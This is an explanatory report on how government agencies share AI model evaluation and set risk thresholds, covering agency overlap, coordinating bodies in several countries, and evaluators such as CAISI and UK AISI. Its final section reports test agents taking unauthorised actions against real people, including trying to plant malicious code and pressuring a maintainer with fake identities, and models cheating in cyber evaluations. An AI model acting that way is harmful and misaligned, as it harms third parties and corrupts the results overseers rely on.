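# How Government Agencies Jointly Evaluate AI Capabilities and Set Risk Thresholds

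## Why one AI model concerns several agencies

In a joint evaluation of AI, several government agencies together examine what an advanced model can do, decide how much danger calls for action, and settle which of them acts. An agency here is any ministry, department, regulator or security service. Each has a mandate, meaning the duties and aims given to it by law or the government, and most of these mandates are older than the technology. The most important models for this work are frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. Developers build them for general use, so a single model can draft a contract, repair a program and explain how a virus enters a cell. Such a model therefore falls partly under several regulators, rather than under one obvious regulator as a new medicine does.

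### The agencies with a claim on a model

Imagine a model that writes software, finds security flaws in other people's programs, and answers biology questions as well as a trained researcher. Its developer plans to sell it to the public within weeks. All the agencies below have some lawful interest in it.

| Agency | Main duties | Questions its officials would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Security service (such as the US National Security Agency) | Gather foreign intelligence; protect sensitive government networks | Which flaws can the model find, and who else will find them with it? |
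| Economics ministry (such as the US Commerce Department) | Promote industry and trade; control exports of sensitive technology | How soon can the developer sell it, and to which countries? |
| Science ministry (such as the US Department of Energy) | Run national laboratories; guard nuclear knowledge | Can laboratories use it? Does it give away anything about weapons? |
| Health department | Support medical research; prepare for epidemics | Will it speed up drug discovery? Could it help someone make a pathogen more dangerous? |
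| Finance ministry and bank supervisors | Keep banks sound and payments running | Could criminals turn it on bank software? |
| Justice department | Prosecute crime; in the United States, also enforce competition law | Who answers when a user commits a crime with it? |
| Data protection authority (one or more in each EU member state) | Protect people's personal data | Did the developer have the right to train on the data it used? |

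The same ability can be a benefit under one agency's mandate and a danger under another's. Officials who protect hospitals and power companies want those organisations to get the flaw-finding model early so they can repair their systems. Intelligence officers may prefer that hardly anyone has it. The health department has to consider both the benefit and the danger within its own mandate, and the data protection authority's question would apply even if the model were harmless. Agencies have overlapping authority when two or more of them may lawfully act on the same model, company or harm.

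### The instruments

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially in areas such as cyberattack or biology. Testers might give the imagined model access to a copy of a company's network and record how far it gets towards taking control. A government's evaluator is the body that runs these tests for it. The US evaluator is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The British evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

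Officials need a threshold as well as test results to decide when a government should act. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, combining its likelihood and severity, above which someone must act. This kind of threshold is the closest to what officials care about but the hardest to estimate.

A capability threshold is a measured ability that triggers action and stands in for risk. For the imagined model, the threshold might be taking over a simulated company network without human help. This kind of threshold does not account for how many people would misuse the ability or how well defenders would cope.

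A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a model falls under a rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate a model's training computation before anyone tests the model, but it is a crude guide to any particular skill.

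Designation is a formal decision that a model or company falls into a category with legal or practical consequences. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created one such category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Pre-release access lets a government test a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters because once a model that can find software flaws is on sale, the people the security service worries about can use it.

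### Where overlap comes from

Such overlap is common in government. The article *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites Farhang and Yaver (2016), who found that the average US law delegates power to almost three executive agencies. Legal scholars nevertheless long studied agencies one at a time, which Freeman and Rossi (2012) set out to correct in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. They use the phrase "shared regulatory space" instead of the usual word, "redundancy", because agencies that share a field seldom do the same work.

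There are several explanations for why lawmakers divide power among agencies. One is that each congressional committee wants the agencies it oversees to get part of any new authority. Its members can then take credit for popular decisions and blame other committees' agencies for unpopular ones. A more charitable explanation is that lawmakers want the expertise of several agencies, or want to make it harder for an interest group to capture the regulator.

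Another explanation is that overlap between agencies is a bargain, which Freeman and Rossi illustrate with vehicle emissions. In their example, the President, the House and the Senate each prefer a different mix of environmental strictness and protection for established manufacturers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), acting alone, would choose a policy outside the range that all three would accept. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, would miss that range on the other side. If both agencies must agree, the likely compromise lies between their positions and may fall within the range. Freeman and Rossi point out that this result is not guaranteed, and lawmakers still have to watch what the agencies do.

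Much overlap, though, is accidental. Legislatures add powers piece by piece over decades, and courts add more. In 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act to cover greenhouse gases, which created a potential overlap between the EPA's power over vehicle emissions and NHTSA's power over fuel economy. *Duplicative Delegations* (Marisam, 2011) finds that grants of the same authority to different agencies are generally unintentional or incidental to some other aim. This explanation seems to fit the imagined model best, because nobody who wrote the laws on bank supervision, espionage or epidemics had in mind one product that would fall under all of them.

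Freeman and Rossi expect committees to resist coordination where they deliberately divided authority to serve constituents, and to tolerate or even support it where the division was accidental. Most of this scholarship concerns the United States, where Congress and the President compete for control of the agencies. Committee politics probably explains less of the division in a parliamentary system, but old statutes accumulate there too.

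### Four ways it goes wrong

Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, restates a scheme from his 2006 article on "overlapping" and "underlapping" jurisdiction that helps sort the failures. A legislature that divides a field between two agencies chooses whether to give each task to one agency or let both act, and whether to cover the whole field or leave part of it to no agency. These choices are independent, so a single law may produce both an overlap and a gap. For the imagined model, bank supervisors and a cybersecurity agency might both have power over a flaw in payment software, while no agency has clear power to demand tests of the biology answers. Gersen adds that the edges of such a gap are usually ambiguous.

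Several agencies may duplicate each other's testing teams, and the developer then has to answer the same questions for each agency under different security rules. Freeman and Rossi describe a similar problem with power lines across US federal land, where applicants had to go to one agency after another, with long delays. Agencies sometimes agree among themselves to avoid duplication. Under a 1954 working agreement, normally only one of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Trade Commission starts a case over prescription drug advertising.

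Gaps in oversight can arise even where agencies have legal authority. In certain areas, the US securities and futures regulators can enforce each other's rules. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) shows why this may not make enforcement more likely: enforcement costs money, each agency would rather the other paid, and both may wait. Agencies also decline authority outright. The paper cites the EPA, which insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and the FDA, which for many years denied that it had any power over tobacco. It would be normal for an agency to treat the imagined model as another agency's responsibility.

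**Agencies can give a developer contradictory orders.** The Federalist Society's announcement for the lawyers' discussion *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes two independent US regulators, one for energy and one for commodity futures, litigating against each other in federal court over which had jurisdiction. An AI developer could face a milder conflict without any lawsuit if prosecutors wanted it to keep records of what users asked the model while a data protection authority ordered it to delete them. Where the law requires every agency to approve a project, any one of them can stop it by refusing.

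**One mandate can crowd out the rest.** This failure is harder to see because, on paper, the agency has neglected nothing. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) explains it with the economics of delegation. Suppose an official has four tasks and her superiors reward the results they can measure. If doing the first task well makes the other three harder, she has reason to avoid it. If the first task is also hard to measure accurately, she gets little credit for doing it well and shifts her effort to the others. An agency in this position will do too much of what is easy to measure and too little of what is hard to measure and interferes with its other tasks.

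Biber's examples include the FDA, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and review new ones quickly, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which must both develop air travel and keep it safe. He argues that the distortion appears even if the agency sincerely shares the legislature's aims and no industry has captured it, as long as the legislature cannot be sure of this and has to judge the agency by results. He concedes that the theory comes largely from work on private firms, and that legislatures cannot adjust rewards as precisely as employers can.

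An economics ministry with an evaluator inside it fits this pattern well, because export contracts are easy to count and prevented attacks don't appear in any statistics. The bias can also run the other way. If a security service will be blamed for an attack but not for medical research that a delay prevented, it has little reason to weigh the research. Biber's model concerns goals within one agency, but it plausibly extends to a lead agency, which runs a joint procedure and answers for its result, because that agency's superiors will mostly reward it for fulfilling its own mandate.

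### The case for keeping some overlap

One of Biber's remedies is, in effect, to add overlap by having a second agency with a different mission watch over the goal that the first one neglects. The second agency may act as a lobbyist, whose comments have little or no legal force, or as a regulator that can block the first agency's decision. The US Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to being a regulator in this sense when other agencies' projects threaten endangered species. A regulator protects the neglected goal better than a lobbyist does, but leads to more litigation and delay.

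Redundancy also protects against one agency's failure. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore oil rig whose main safety regulator has grown lax, and a Coast Guard inspection that finds the fault anyway. If two evaluators each miss a dangerous ability one time in five, and their errors are independent, both miss it only one time in twenty-five. A second team using the same test questions would help much less, because its errors would not be independent of the first team's.

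The argument from rivalry is more contested. In Gersen's (2014) account, agencies that fear losing authority will invest in knowledge because the legislature can later give the whole field to an agency that has made that investment. This assumes that agencies want more authority, and his earlier survey found only mixed evidence that they do. He also notes that shared authority may tempt both agencies to put in less effort when legislators can see outcomes but not effort. Baker (2013), however, uses the US communications industry to argue in *Antitrust Enforcement And Sectoral Regulation* that competition is safer when antitrust agencies and an industry regulator both have jurisdiction.

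Merging the agencies into a single AI agency would give up these benefits and might not end the disputes. The US government assembled the Department of Homeland Security from parts of more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, but Freeman and Rossi note that quarrels over drug and immigration enforcement persisted. They argue that merging financial regulators would likewise turn a problem between agencies into a problem inside one. Replying to them, Biber (2012) calls decision-making by multiple agencies a fundamental problem that will always raise questions about how far to lump different issues together.

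### Tools for managing it

The remaining option is coordination, whose tools Freeman and Rossi sort into four groups. One group, consultation duties, varies widely in strength. The weakest laws merely permit one agency to ask another's opinion. Stronger ones require it to ask, then to publish a reply, then to follow the advice unless doing so would conflict with its own legal duties. The strongest require the other agency's consent. A health department that can only comment on a model's release has much less power than one that can refuse consent, though both might be described as "consulted" in a press release.

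Agreements between agencies, usually called memoranda of understanding, are the most common tool. They divide tasks, set procedures for sharing information or commit the parties to a joint programme. Courts generally cannot enforce them.

Joint rules go further, because two agencies write a single policy, as the EPA and NHTSA did for vehicle emissions and fuel economy. The last group is presidential direction, through White House councils, task forces and central review of regulations. The public blames the President when agencies work against each other, so the President has a motive to coordinate them that Congress often lacks, but cannot set aside duties imposed by statute. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, drew on the study for a recommendation that favours joint rules, agreements and consultation.

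An agreement between agencies may achieve little by itself, as the permits for power lines show. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and the next year the department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum that kept it as the lead agency. Applicants still had to go from agency to agency. In 2009, after months of negotiation that included a White House office, nine agencies signed a new memorandum with integrated reviews, clear timelines and a single administrative record. It also moved the lead role to the departments that manage the land, or to the energy regulator for other applications. Freeman and Rossi conclude that such memoranda may need a central coordinator to work when agencies are reluctant to agree.

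## Coordinating bodies at the centre of government

A coordinating body is a council, committee, task force or office that brings agencies together, whether or not it has power to bind them. At the centre of government, it answers to a president, a prime minister or a ruling party. A White House office took part in the talks that led to the 2009 power-line memorandum, and governments have since set up central offices and councils for AI too. These central bodies usually take one of five forms.

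A leader's task force is the quickest to create, because a president can announce it and name its leaders in a single social media post. A statutory headquarters of ministers needs an act of parliament, and its members sit on it because of the offices they hold. In a presidential committee, the president chairs a group of ministers and outside specialists. A party commission belongs to a ruling party rather than the state, which in China places it above the ministries. An advisory group gives opinions but doesn't make the decisions.

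A coordinating body's chair, legal basis and members are more useful for judging its power than its name, which is a poor guide. It also matters whether the body can bind an agency, whether it has staff and money, and what it has decided so far.

### The US Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that manages the federal workforce. The group reports to Trump and to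 his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Unlike intelligence, consumer protection and military research, the personnel office has no obvious reason to be involved with frontier models, though the government does need to hire people who understand them. Kupor also knows the industry. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, he was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. None of the four leaders comes from the Departments of Commerce, Energy or Health, although CAISI is part of Commerce and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had imposed export controls on the AI developer Anthropic in June.

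The wider membership fills some of these gaps. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles among the members. The Croatian outlet N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, relaying Politico, adds officials from the National Security Agency and the health department. Two outsiders, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Sacks, advise on national security and technology respectively.

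The Force has a charter but was not created by statute. The White House had released no official details of the Force's powers when UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relayed a Deutsche Welle account. Most of what outsiders know about the charter comes from copies obtained by the Wall Street Journal and Politico. Three people familiar with the discussions confirmed to Politico that its copy was genuine.

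According to these accounts, the charter covers many subjects but gives the Force little power. The Force is to examine financial services, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. It is to work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FTC on its recommendations, some of which may concern legislation. It can also propose ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities. Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave industry primarily responsible for managing risk.

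The Force cannot bind an agency by itself. But it has access to the President, who can order most agencies to act on its advice, though not to ignore duties set by Congress. Press accounts of the charter mention no budget or permanent staff, and all four leaders also run other organisations.

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted the charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the adoption opened a 120-day window, which closes on 12 February 2027, counting from the meeting. By then the Force must give Trump and Wiles a report on the risks of AI and the government's role in dealing with them. N1 lists the report's main subjects as threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The Force could end after the 120 days, or Wiles may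 extend its work or transfer its functions to an agency.

At that meeting, the members agreed to commission a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the White House's September accord with AI companies, and Michael will build a channel for developers to warn the government of breaches. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, there are also plans for a coordination committee for law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the FTC among its members. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

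Particle.news' *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI* describes PCAST as an advisory body with no regulatory power and room for 24 members. The initial list includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and the investor Marc Andreessen. OnMSFT describes Andreessen as a backer of OpenAI, and his firm formerly employed Kupor. These people know a great deal about AI that officials do not, but several of them would also pay part of the cost of any strict threshold that the report recommended.

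Sacks co-chairs PCAST with Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, and also advises the Force that ordered PCAST's report. His two roles could help the bodies work together, but they make the report a weaker outside check on the Force's conclusions.

Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had heard nothing of the plan before its launch. Four people from the technology sector told Politico that the industry had received no general notice either. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer. Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations.

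### The Justice Department's counterpart

On 13 October, two days before the Force first met, a Justice Department memorandum set up the department's own Super Intelligence Task Force. The department announced it on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it.

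National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the six functions in the memorandum. The task force is to organise the department's criminal and civil AI enforcement and to "deconflict" cases, which means keeping two offices from working against each other on the same matter. It is also to recommend enforcement priorities and be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its other functions are to write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and to advise on legislation that would promote innovation without burdensome regulation.

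The new body's remaining function is to take over the work of an older AI task force, which then-Attorney General Pam Bondi announced in January 2026. Trump had ordered the creation of that task force in a December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) to challenge state AI laws in court. The new body therefore has to coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and lawsuits against states that regulate it. Both fit within a justice department's mandate, but state officials may be slower to share evidence with an office that could sue them.

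The memorandum also says that prosecutors and other parts of the department should notify the task force, at its request, when they seek to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they seek charges or settle. According to the National Law Review, this does not appear to create a separate approval requirement. The Review expects the extra step to slow investigations and to give defence lawyers somewhere besides the local prosecutor's office to argue their case.

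Unlike the Force, this arrangement coordinates only offices that answer to the Attorney General, who can settle a dispute between the FBI and a prosecutor by giving an order. Clayton has no such authority over the Treasury or the FTC. Mirror bodies could still make a central task force more effective, because each department would agree on a single position before meeting the others. But they could add delay at every step if they became permanent gatekeepers.

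### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, set up an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The Prime Minister heads it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The Cabinet Office does the staff work. Under the Act the headquarters drafts a national basic plan for AI, and it may ask ministries, local governments and public bodies for documents, opinions and explanations.

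The Act sets no fines for developers and does not let the headquarters overrule a ministry that is using its own statutory powers. The headquarters' influence over ministries comes from the Cabinet. The ministers who discuss the plan at the headquarters also adopt it as a Cabinet decision, which in Japan must be unanimous, so a minister who objects has to do so before adoption or accept the result. This works well for a plan that every ministry can accept, but it seems less suited to an urgent dispute about a single model, because any minister can block a decision.

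The headquarters first met in September 2025, with Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba as chair. He left office the following month. His successor, Sanae Takaichi, took over as chair, and her Cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December.

South Korea's presidential AI committee has outlasted the president who created it. President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the National AI Committee by presidential decree in September 2024 and chaired it himself. In December he declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him. Twelve days after the impeachment vote, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the committee a statutory basis. An acting president chaired a meeting in February 2025. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, relaunched it in September 2025 as the National AI Strategy Committee, again with the President as chair.

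Ministers and outside specialists sit on the committee together, and a support office prepares its work. The committee has more control over ministries than Japan's headquarters does. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which covers research and digital technology, must draw up a basic plan every three years and get the committee's approval for it. The committee can also recommend changes to laws and practices, and the head of the agency concerned must then draw up an improvement plan. This is much weaker than a power to give orders, because the agency writes the plan itself. The ministry, not the committee, enforces the Act against companies.

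Lee's committee published a draft national action plan in December 2025, and the Act took effect the next month. The draft covers computing infrastructure, industry and skills as well as safety. A committee with such a broad remit may have little time to consider a disputed test result, and a president has even less, so the people who prepare its meetings will probably decide many of the smaller questions.

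### India and China

India built its arrangement without a new law. In November 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published AI governance guidelines that propose a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across the government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would support the group with specialists in fields such as law, machine learning, AI safety and cybersecurity. A January 2026 white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser stated that the Adviser would chair the group and that ministries, regulators and policy advisers would take part. It placed the expert committee inside the electronics ministry.

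The guidelines are voluntary and based on the premise that existing laws can deal with most of the risks. Under this design, the group cannot give orders to a bank regulator or the home ministry. Having a scientific adviser as chair helps because he has no industry programme or enforcement record to defend. But he lacks the rank of a cabinet minister, so a reluctant ministry could stall unless the Prime Minister took an interest. Separating the experts from the officials is still useful because the experts can describe what a model can do before the officials argue about what to do with it.

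In China, coordination takes place mostly within the Communist Party. Xi Jinping heads the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which sets policy for the internet and data. The commission's office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the public-facing regulator, are one organisation with two names. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, headed by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. The Ministry of Science and Technology does the commission's daily work. That year's reorganisation also moved some of the ministry's industrial duties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

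Even in China's centralised system, different bodies coordinate different parts of AI policy. Broadly, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services for the public and pays much attention to what political content they may produce. The industry ministry promotes production and works on technical standards, while the science ministry deals with research and its ethics. The State Council, China's cabinet, gave the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, the job of coordinating the August 2025 "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry and public services.

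The agencies often settle the boundaries between their responsibilities in joint rules, one of the tools that Freeman and Rossi describe. Seven agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, both ministries and the police ministry, jointly issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Each department supervises the services within its own responsibilities, which still overlap, but all of them apply the same rules.

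China's party commissions can bind ministries without a statute because the party controls the careers of ministry leaders. This gives them a stronger hold over ministries than any other body described here has. They are also difficult to assess because they publish little about their disagreements. An outsider who sees only the finished rule cannot tell whether the security side or the industry side gave way, or whether they disagreed at all.

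### The forms compared

| Body | Chair | Legal basis | Members | Hold over agencies | Staff and money | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Director of National Intelligence | President's announcement; charter | Senior officials, two outside advisers | Recommends; the President can order | No budget reported | Charter; risk report commissioned |
| Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | Prime Minister | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | All ministers | Can request information; plan needs a Cabinet decision | Cabinet Office | First basic plan, December 2025 |
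| South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee | President | Decree, later the AI Basic Act | Ministers and outside specialists | Approves the basic plan; agencies must act on its recommendations with a plan of their own | Support office | Draft action plan, December 2025 |
| India's AI Governance Group (as designed) | Principal Scientific Adviser | Government guidelines | Ministries, regulators, policy advisers | None by law | Expert committee in the electronics ministry | Voluntary guidelines preceded it |
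| China's central party commissions | Xi Jinping (cyberspace); Ding Xuexiang (science) | Party decision | Senior party and state officials | Party authority over ministries | Cyberspace regulator and science ministry serve as offices | Little published; agencies issue the rules |
| US science advisers (PCAST) | David Sacks and Michael Kratsios | Executive order | Mainly technology executives | None | No budget reported | Risk report for the Force to come |

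The bodies in this table that have a statute are not consistently more powerful than those without one. China's commissions have the most power even though no statute establishes them, while Japan's headquarters has a detailed statute but has to rely on persuasion. Bodies with a statute are more permanent, which matters for the dispute over who should chair a coordinating body.

### Does it help to have a chair close to the leader?

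The argument for such a chair is that a person known to speak for the president or prime minister can settle disputes between ministers. Two ministers of equal rank cannot give each other orders, and a junior official cannot give orders to either.

Events in Washington in the first half of 2026 give this argument some support. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model, could harm the financial sector. Wiles did not normally deal with AI, but she was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact between the government and Anthropic. Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but he had influence because the President and the private sector trusted him.

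Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, coordinates cyber policy for the White House. According to Axios's unnamed sources, he thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two men worked closely together. If the sources are right, Cairncross's coordinating role in the White House did not give him authority over a cabinet secretary whom the President listened to.

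Personal trust is also the weak point of the arrangement, because it is lost when the official leaves. Sacks was the administration's first "AI czar", an informal title for an official who oversees a subject on the president's behalf. A January 2025 executive order, which CounselStack reproduces, gave his post, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a leading part in writing a national AI Action Plan within 180 days, alongside the President's assistants for science and for national security. The White House published the plan that July. A small group close to the President had met a short deadline, which is probably the best evidence for the czar model.

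Sacks held the role until March 2026. By June, Axios reported that influence had spread among a larger group that included Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who was carrying on Sacks's agenda. Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the policy, was about to leave, as was Cairncross's head of policy. Fortune (2026) reported that CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the post within days in the spring, and that unnamed officials said they had not known of his appointment. The President did not name a new czar until October.

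Sacks's departure only partly explains this. Advanced cyber models raised the stakes in the same months, and he might also have quarrelled with the Treasury had he stayed. He also remained involved, co-chairing PCAST and now advising the Force. But his post had no deputy who automatically took over and no fixed membership that kept meeting, so when he left, officials had to work out again who was in charge.

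The closest comparison is South Korea, where the committee's founder, President Yoon, lost office altogether. The committee still met under an acting president and continued under a successor from the opposing party. It probably helped that the chair belonged to whoever was president rather than to a named favourite, and that the National Assembly wrote the committee into law while Yoon was suspended. Japan's experience after a change of prime minister was similar, but it was a much easier test because the same party stayed in power.

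US law has examples of this approach on a smaller scale. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress created an AI steering committee for the Pentagon (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). The act makes the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs, requires quarterly meetings and sets a deadline for a report. Because the co-chair seats are tied to these offices, a new president who replaces the officeholders still cannot lawfully let the seats lapse.

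A statute does not guarantee a body influence, however, and successive administrations have found it easier to start a new body than to use the one they inherited. Congress provided for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in a 2020 law, but the committee operated only under President Biden before Trump returned to office. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* describes how its members then voted for ten proposals without knowing whether anyone in the new administration would want them. Some links on the committee's website, including the one to members' biographies, already led to the White House's site. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is even older; MIT Technology Review covered it when Kratsios announced it in 2018.

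A remaining objection is that a coordinating body adopts its chair's mandate, as one would expect from Biber's theory. A director of national intelligence, for example, might treat every model as a source of secrets or a foreign threat, and give less weight to a hospital's interest in early access or a citizen's interest in privacy.

Clayton's public remarks suggest a different bias. *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, in The Business Times, relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which he said the group's purpose is to keep the United States the leader in AI and put Americans' interests first. He said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that the leading country can deal better with the dangers. Keeping that lead is the President's priority more than the intelligence agencies'. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission,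 which regulates financial markets, and he has pointed to it and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. His earlier career may shape his views as much as his present office does.

If so, replacing him with someone from another agency would not be enough. Closeness to the leader lets a chair settle disputes, but it also makes the leader's aims hard to question. The Force has some counterweights, such as a vice chair from the FTC and a charter that covers civil liberties, but neither gives a dissenting agency the right to file a written objection and get an answer. The report due in February will be the first real evidence of how much those counterweights matter, particularly if it recommends any duty that the companies on PCAST would rather avoid. After that, Wiles can extend the Force, let it lapse or hand its functions to an agency. If she chooses an agency, that agency's mandate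 will matter more than Clayton's.

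## Who tests models for the whole government

Whichever office takes over the Force's work will need to know what a model can do before making decisions about it, and few agencies can find that out alone. A bank supervisor has no staff who can break into computer networks, and a security service has little reason to show a health department its methods. Several governments have therefore set up a shared evaluator that tests a model once for all the agencies with an interest in it.

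The US evaluator, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST (2025) announced that the center would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Developers avoid some duplication because they can sign one agreement instead of negotiating with six agencies. The center's autumn 2026 name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, uses Trump's preferred term. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order on 29 September to replace the words "artificial intelligence".

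### From the agreement to the report

Developers voluntarily give CAISI access to the models it evaluates. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. Under the terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before its public release and again afterwards, and can do some of the work in classified facilities.

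By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not yet released. Judging by that number, developers seem to cooperate. But NIST did not name the models or mention any developer delaying or changing a release because of a result.

CAISI's choice of tests determines which agencies get their questions answered. To make that choice, it convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates the group to November 2024, a month after the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for agencies to work together on AI safety. The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity,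 critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST's list is not exhaustive, but it omits privacy, consumer fraud and competition, so regulators in those fields may have to do their own testing.

The testers also choose between public tests and their own. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) describes two tests. One was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages. The other was a simulated company network. A public test is easier for outsiders to repeat and check than an evaluator's own, but it is also easier for developers to prepare for, because they can train their models on it.

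Testing models on some subjects requires classified expertise from other agencies. A Commerce Department scientist can't write a good test of nuclear weapons knowledge without facts that the Department of Energy keeps secret, and the questions alone could reveal which facts matter. TRAINS began with the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together, and hold red-teaming exercises, in which experts play the attacker. Pacific Northwest, one of the ten laboratories, said when it joined that it welcomed the chance to examine models before deployment (PNNL, 2024).

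The Treasury was not a founding member of the taskforce. Its secretary later worried about Mythos. An agency outside the taskforce has to ask for results or wait for a public report.

For testing, developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST. Testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every dangerous request, and agencies want to know what would happen if someone stole the model or found a way around the refusals. The results therefore show the most the model can do, which may be much more than a paying customer could get from it.

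Testing in this way is itself dangerous, as UK AISI learned in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

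UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovery and found no evidence of real-world harm. It admitted that it had not revisited its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that the problem was caught by general security monitoring, not by monitoring built for the test. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. UK AISI has since started to tighten network controls and add live monitoring. A shared evaluator needs security staff as well as scientists because it holds many of the most capable models in their least restricted form.

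Evaluators also have to review what the model did during the run, because a score based only on final answers can be too high if the model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

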